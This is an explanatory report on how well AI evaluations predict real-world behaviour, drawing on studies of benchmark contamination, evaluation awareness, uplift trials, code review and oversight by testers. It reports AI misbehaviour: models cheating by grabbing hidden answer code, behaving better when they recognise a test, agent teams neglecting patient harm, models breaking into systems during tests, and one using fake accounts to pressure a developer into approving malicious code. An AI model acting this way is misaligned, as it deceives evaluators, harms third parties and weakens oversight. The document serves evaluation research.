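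GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run with the same agent program. In one task, it obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer. An automatic check would have recorded a success, although the model had not done the work the task was meant to measure.

The result depended almost entirely on how the testers treated such attempts. When METR (2026) counted them as failures, its usual practice, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

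Counting a cheating run as a failure may also be wrong, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. METR used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR also found the result reassuring in one way, because a developer that catches open misbehaviour would probably catch worse misbehaviour too. METR could become more worried if a future model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

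Other models have behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat on some of AISI's cybersecurity tests, though more capable models did not consistently cheat more often. A setup mistake made one test impossible to solve, and a model's persistent attempts set off AISI's security alarm. When AISI questioned models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

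### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, weakens the step from test to use even if the model does every task honestly. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.5 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 per cent

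and users, whose tasks it takes to be real, will get 5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would only give a more precise estimate of 0.95.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) that this had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. But a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it behaved differently as a result. A model that always suspects a test, even in real use, might behave the same way there as it does in tests.

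The best comparison so far is Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), which studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the stated purpose was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

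The models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly had the largest gaps. A model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue past a warning. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change in the more worrying direction. On a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, because a line that mentions behaviour hints at what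 the test is for.

Testers cannot solve this by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, because the remaining runs may not be typical and the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. It found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the model's text never mentioned a grader.

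### What the defences cost

No single defence covers all of these problems, so testers have to combine several.

| Defence | Leaked answers | Lucky selection | Forbidden shortcuts | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Yes, while they stay secret | Only if developers can't keep retrying | No | No |
| Fresh tasks | Yes | Yes, if only new results count | No | No |
| Audits of transcripts | Sometimes | No | Often | Only if it leaves a trace |
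| More realistic tests | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |

When a tester holds out tasks by keeping them private, outsiders can't rerun the test or look for faults in it. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI didn't publish its audit of the benchmark until 2026. A private benchmark with as many faulty tasks might mislead people for longer. Private tasks are also expensive. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI uses experts to write the tasks and trained reviewers to grade the answers.

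A private test also becomes less secret with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's own computers. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every question visitors ask those models. A private test is therefore safest the first time it is used, unless the developer has agreed not to keep or train on the questions.

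Testers can replace old tasks with new ones before models trained on the old ones distort the results much. Outsiders can repeat the procedure but not the exact test, and if a score changes between March and June, the cause may be a change in either the model or the questions. Testers can reduce these problems by also running older models on the new questions and by publishing each set of questions after retiring it. Outsiders can then check the earlier results in full, though only after people have relied on them.

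In a transcript audit, people or AI monitors read the record of what a model did, not just its final answer. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. It also admits that its automated monitor may miss some cheating and that the checking slows its work.

An audit makes a score depend on judgement, as METR's three estimates show. An outsider who wants to repeat the audit needs both the transcripts and the rule for deciding which runs count as cheating. Testers often can't publish transcripts without revealing private tasks. Even AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Testers who can't publish everything could at least report the score under each way of counting, as METR did, so that readers can see how much the score depends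 on the auditors' decisions.

More realistic tests give a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations from a recent release, with details that identify the users removed. The testers keep the opening of each conversation and let the new model continue it. Because the openings come from real users, they also cover situations that a test writer might not think of. This realism does not establish how well such tests predict behaviour after release.

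The main drawback of this defence is that the public can't repeat the test. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Outsiders can apply the method to other conversations, but they can't check the published result. Anyone could repeat the test if it used conversations that users had agreed to make public. But such a collection would probably leave out the conversations people most want to keep private, including some where a bad answer could do the most harm, and developers could train on it once it was public.

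## Do AI test results predict what happens in use?

AI test results predict what happens in use when the test closely resembles the use, but few tests do. Researchers have compared test results with real use in medicine, laboratory biology and programming, and each time the models did better on the test. Weather forecasting is a rare case in which the public test is nearly the same as real use, because anyone can check a forecast against the weather a few days later.

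These gaps can exist even when no answers have leaked and the model doesn't recognise the test. Concrete engineers made mistakes involving range, instruments, scale and time without anyone cheating, and an AI test run honestly can mislead in similar ways.

### What a benchmark is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Reasoning in an AI model is similar, since a right answer may come from reasoning or from memory.

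One way to check a test is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of the many mathematics benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the rest. Their scores should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores for unrelated abilities. If mathematics scores correlate just as closely with history scores, the benchmarks may only be measuring model size.

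Many benchmark makers do not check whether their results predict what happens in use. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure, and 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness".

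Some of the resulting errors are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues point out that the questions in AIME, an American mathematics competition, use numbers that students can handle without a calculator. A model's score on them would not predict how accurately it calculates with larger numbers, where language models make more mistakes.

On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement between the reviewers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers in the review also predate most of the benchmarks that developers now report. A benchmark could also predict use well even if its makers never argued that it would. Studies that put the same models through both a test and something closer to real use provide stronger evidence.

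### Novices in a laboratory

Models outperform experts on several written tests of laboratory biology, which has raised fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory.

They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

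The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models may have helped people grow cells, since 68.8 per cent of those with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the models' favour about 6 per cent of the time. People with models also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

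So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the lower rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a huge effect, but a moderate one remains possible.

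In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to models raised novices' accuracy on on-screen biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to over 17. Both studies tested novices, so beginners asking poor questions can't be the only reason the results differed. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models also often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and these errors were hard for a novice to notice.

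The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available only in its last two weeks or so. Today's frontier models are more than a year newer, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out whether the result still holds.

### Patients who leave out a symptom

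A trial led by the University of Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), made a similar comparison in medicine. Doctors wrote ten short cases, and 1,298 people in Britain tried to work out what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

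When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of them and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation. Users left out symptoms that were in the written case, and they did not always pick up the model's correct suggestions. The researchers also tried a cheap way to make a test more realistic, having a language model play the patient, but this did not predict the failures they saw with real people.

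All three models date from 2024. A newer model that asked better questions might close much of the gap, but its score on written cases could not show this, because a written case already supplies the answers to those questions. The trial was also a simulation in which healthy people read about an illness, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms better or worse.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

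Programming tests are much closer to the real task, but the results still differ. A repair passes the benchmark SWE-bench Verified if it passes a set of automatic tests. In a real open-source project, maintainers read each proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and decide whether to merge it into the project's code.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged years earlier, without being told which were by machines. They would have merged only about 68 per cent of the human-written changes. Some of the rejections must therefore come from differences in taste or from the artificial setting, so METR divided every model's result by 68 per cent. For example, if maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's attempts,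 its adjusted score is 50 per cent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Sometimes the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases it broke something else or did not fix the reported bug.

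The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time. It also stressed that the models had one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. With better instructions, the same models might have satisfied the maintainers more often.

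The coding company Cognition built a benchmark to close this gap. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria, called blockers, check for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others cover qualities such as readability and affect only how high a passing solution scores.

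Some of the checks are ones a careful reviewer would make. If the model has written tests for its repair, the grader runs them on the unrepaired code. They should fail there, because a test that passes can't detect the bug. Another check limits which files the model may change.

One task shows how code can work and still be poor. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, it used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was correct, but if a programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these would go to the new place.

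Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which appeared in October, has larger tasks and asks more of the model's judgement. A request may mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, tends to specify exactly what it wants. These are some of the scores at launch:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (per cent) | FrontierCode 2.0 (per cent) | Drop (points) |
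|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |

SWE-2 was close behind the leaders on version 1.1 but fell behind Grok and Gemini on the new version. A buyer who chose it for its version 1.1 score might have been disappointed with it on bigger or vaguer jobs.

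FrontierCode very probably measures useful code better than SWE-bench Verified does. But it can't show whether METR's gap has closed for newer models, because its score is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. A passing solution can earn less than full marks, so Opus 5.5's score of 45.5 per cent means that at least that share of its solutions cleared every blocker, and the true share could be much higher. Language models also do some of the grading. The best evidence would come from submitting several models' changes to real projects and checking whether the models with higher scores got more of them merged.

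Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a lot of experience with real use. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research describes Claude Fable 5 as the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer's testimony in its supplier's marketing, so it should count for much less than a record of which changes were merged.

### One safe agent, nine less safe ones

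A test of one agent may be a poor guide to how several agents work together. The engineer of Berlin's Victoria Warehouse took a similar risk when he did separate calculations for its beams and columns, although they bent as one frame.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

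Nobody could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the lowest possible average

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and compared the share of sepsis cases caught. In a second job, a news recommender, the agents had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

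| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team against single agent (points) | Change in recommendations free of misinformation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

With Mythos Preview, the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, yet the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent on the recommender. An operator could not have predicted the size of either gap from tests of one agent or from the other gap, and newer models did not reliably do better.

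Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they saw it. Averaged over the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference was only 4 points among runs where agents matched on whether they tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control which agents did these things. In the recommender job, the same behaviors explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

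Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any agent's code. The basic team was rather badly organised, since its programmers could not message each other. All the models were also Claude models. Other teams could do better or worse, so a company that plans to use a team of agents should test that team.

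### Forecasts that a storm can check

Hurricane forecasting works much better. Every six hours while a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where the storm's centre will be up to five days ahead. Meteorologists later work out where the centre actually went. The error is the distance between the two positions, and they can calculate it the same way for an official forecast or an AI model's.

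The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry did this for the 2026 season up to 6 September in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the official forecasts. Its advantage was biggest at five days, when its errors were up to 30 per cent smaller. The two were about equally accurate in predicting how strong storms would be.

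The score predicts use so well partly because it measures what people need from the forecast. A town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know where the storm will go, and the score is the error in that prediction. It is also clear afterwards where the storm went. Two meteorologists may place its centre a few miles apart, but they won't disagree as METR's maintainers did about whether a piece of code was acceptable. Forecasters also get a new result every few hours, so they soon notice if a model gets worse.

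A forecast also doesn't change what a storm does, and contamination isn't a problem because a model can't have been trained on a storm that hasn't formed yet. A prediction of how many people the storm would injure would be much harder to score, because people react to forecasts. If the warning persuaded them to leave, it would prevent injuries and make the prediction wrong. Many uses of AI have this difficulty. Someone who attacks a company's computers will look for whatever the AI guarding them fails to notice, including faults that no test has covered.

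Forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, so a hundred forecasts of five storms are much weaker evidence than a hundred forecasts of a hundred different storms. Results from part of one season also can't show how well the model will forecast a kind of storm that comes once in twenty years.

### What 300 clean tests leave open

Rare failures are a problem even for a test that resembles use perfectly. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

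(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

A tester with only this record can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses, though the model may well be much better than that. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (per cent) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
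|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |

A developer can automate 30,000 short conversations but couldn't run 30,000 trials like those Hong and colleagues ran. The trials must also be independent, so running each of 30 questions ten times doesn't count as 300 trials.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of what users will do. Suppose an agent receives conflicting instructions from two people in one use in a hundred, and fails half the time when it does. It will fail in 0.5 per cent of all uses, or 5,000 times in a million. If the testers didn't think to include conflicting instructions, they will see none of these failures, whether they run 300 trials or 3 million.

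Testers who do know about the danger can test for it directly. In 300 randomly chosen trials, only about three would involve conflicting instructions. If all 300 involve them and none fails, the failure rate in that situation is probably below 1 per cent. Since the situation makes up only a hundredth of all uses, it should cause no more than about 100 failures in a million uses. Engineers do much the same when they load the weakest part of a floor, though they usually know which part is weakest, while AI testers may not know which situation is most dangerous.

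Another advantage for concrete testers is that one test covers every lighter load of the same kind. A sound beam that has just carried 1,000 pounds at its middle will also carry 900 pounds there. But passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that an AI model will pass an easier one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) notes that models may solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

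### Does AI have a beam theory?

Beam theory let engineers use a few measurements to predict how a beam nobody had built would behave. The closest thing in AI is probably a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model improves as its developer makes it larger and trains it on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

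L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling both N and D takes about four times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.89.

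Such formulas can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Users don't care about loss, though. A fall from 1.94 to 1.89 usually means a better model, but nobody can tell from the formula whether the model can now repair a program or will ask permission before deleting a file. Later training can also change a model's behaviour a lot, as it did when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

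Developers can draw similar curves for benchmark scores, which are closer to what users care about. Zhou and colleagues object that these curves depend heavily on how many hard questions the benchmark contains, and flatten once models get nearly everything right.

Their own method is more like beam theory because it measures load and strength separately. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, each running from 0 to 5 and above. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. They test a model on those questions to find its ability on each scale, which is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a question needs level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, and the tester can see why.

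To turn the ratings into predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on each model's past results. They compared it with two programs that used the wording of the questions, one a language model trained for the task and the other based on the average meaning of the words. The next table shows how well each program told successes from failures. Each figure is the chance that the program rated the model as more likely to succeed on a question it got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

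| Questions to predict | Demand scales | Trained language model | Average word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales made little difference on familiar tasks but a good deal on new benchmarks, where a method based on average word meanings did no better than guessing. The program's estimates of the chance of success were also accurate, with an average error of only about 4 percentage points even on new benchmarks. Such estimates could help a company decide which of several models should answer a question, or when to pass it to a person.

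These predictions would be a poor basis for promising that a system is safe. They were weaker for the most capable models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, partly because there were too few questions hard enough to show its limits. The 15 models in the study are now old, and even fewer of the questions would presumably be hard for the best models of late 2026.

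Microsoft's *ADeLe*, written after the method was published in Nature, presents it as a way to predict performance on new tasks. In the study, though, the new tasks were benchmark questions whose answers a program could mark. Few required an agent to act over a long period, and none involved a novice at a laboratory bench.

The scales also measure what a model can do, while many failures in use depend on what it tends to do. Srinivasan and colleagues' agents had the same abilities alone and in a team. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for tendencies that affect safety, but a tendency may be harder to measure than an ability if it changes with the agent's surroundings.

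Beam theory also rests on laws that hold for every beam. Nichols could therefore show by calculation that engineers had misread their tests of flat slabs, even though the floors had passed. Someone who doubts an AI score has no such laws to calculate from and usually has to run another test.

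## Who should run AI tests, and how much should they publish?

Several kinds of tester should examine a frontier AI system, because none has both full access and full independence. The developer knows the system best but profits from its release, while outsiders have less reason to judge it favorably but usually see much less of it. Testers should publish enough for readers to check their reasoning, and if a finding is too dangerous to publish, they should report it to someone with the power to act on it. As of late 2026, developers still decide most of this themselves, including who may test a model before release and for how long.

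### Four kinds of tester

Anthropic tests itself in great detail. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains things that nobody could have discovered just by using Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the most serious is that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not screen its contractors' chats with the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

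A developer can also miss things even when it searches carefully. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had skipped. They noticed the set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad.

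Outside testers make mistakes too. All four break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, and a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic, in the same announcement, called pooled or government funding a better arrangement. But a tester can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's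 summary.

A government institute doesn't need an AI developer's fees. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the British institute AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI published a report on the incident even though it had happened in its own test. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. If Anthropic had been the only tester, readers might have seen only one explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

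Anyone with an account can run the fourth kind of test, as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2. But these testers get access to the model after its release, usually with all its safeguards on, so they learn little about what it could do without them.

| Who tests | Independence | Access | Expertise | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Everything | Knows the model best | Prints what it chooses, unless a law requires more |
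| An outsider the developer hires or invites | Partial | Whatever the developer allows | Depends on the firm | Depends on the agreement |
| A government institute | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Often early, and sometimes with safeguards off | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | May keep dangerous results secret |
| Anyone with public access | Full, unless the tester works for a rival | The released product | Very uneven | Can publish nearly everything |

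### METR's review of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it could also read an internal Anthropic review and interview staff.

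Anthropic's case has eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment in everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The claims partly back one another up, so the conclusion could hold even if one of them is wrong.

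Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

This endorsement is much weaker than it first appears. A floor may be safe because it is strong or because nobody has yet put anything heavy on it, and the second reason lasts only until somebody does. METR took reassurance from the limits of the last model, and each more capable model takes some of that reassurance away.

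The doubt about methods matters as much, because a clean result is only as informative as the test's power to produce a bad one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that a sound model would pass the developer's tests 95 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass them 60 per cent of the time, then after a pass the chance that the model is misaligned is

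(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.066, or about 7 per cent

The tests have hardly changed the reader's mind. If a misaligned model would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the same result would lower the chance that the model is misaligned to about 0.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but nobody has good real ones, which is largely what METR is complaining about.

METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave these examples out, since a list of what the monitors miss would help anyone trying to get past them, perhaps including a future model. But somebody who read only the public report would still have trusted the monitoring too much.

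Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic seems not to have published a detailed reply. Five days earlier, it had changed the terms for later reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

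The October review fits a pattern. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

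In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. This time, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has accepted Anthropic's verdict on the risk three times in 2026, each time with a serious reservation. This could be evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, or that it always ends up agreeing. The three reviews aren't enough to tell which, because METR has yet to review an Anthropic model that it thought posed a high risk.

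### The dispute over openness

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If outsiders could see the evidence, they could judge those questions themselves.

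She also expects more detailed publication to help developers learn from each other. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately with competitors, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from what is public. System cards and risk reports rarely give enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could also join in. If evaluators have to show their evidence, readers can tell which ones are good, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

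Cotra doesn't think full openness is possible. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence are that some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Testers also have a reason to keep their questions private, because published questions can end up in a model's training data.

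These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Publishing a test question does no harm once testers have stopped using it. A software flaw is much less dangerous after everyone has installed the patch, so testers can often publish the details of a cyberattack months later. Instructions for making a pathogen more deadly could stay dangerous for decades. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold information from competitors, but hardly from a regulator that must keep it confidential.

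Most of the useful evidence withheld in November was withheld for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a safety argument for this, since a faster race would leave every company less time for caution, but a company that cared only about staying ahead would also want to withhold the information.

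### Between full publication and secrecy

Testers can publish their methods and results without the tasks, as the STREAM standard proposes for chemical and biological tests. But readers then can't check the tasks for faults, and OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks found many faulty tasks.

A trusted body can keep the test questions secret and run every developer's model on them, as NIST has begun to do with image models. To prevent leaks, it would have to run the models on its own computers, so developers of closed models would have to trust it with their weights, which are valuable enough to attract thieves. The body also has to let someone check its questions, because any mistakes in them will affect every model's results.

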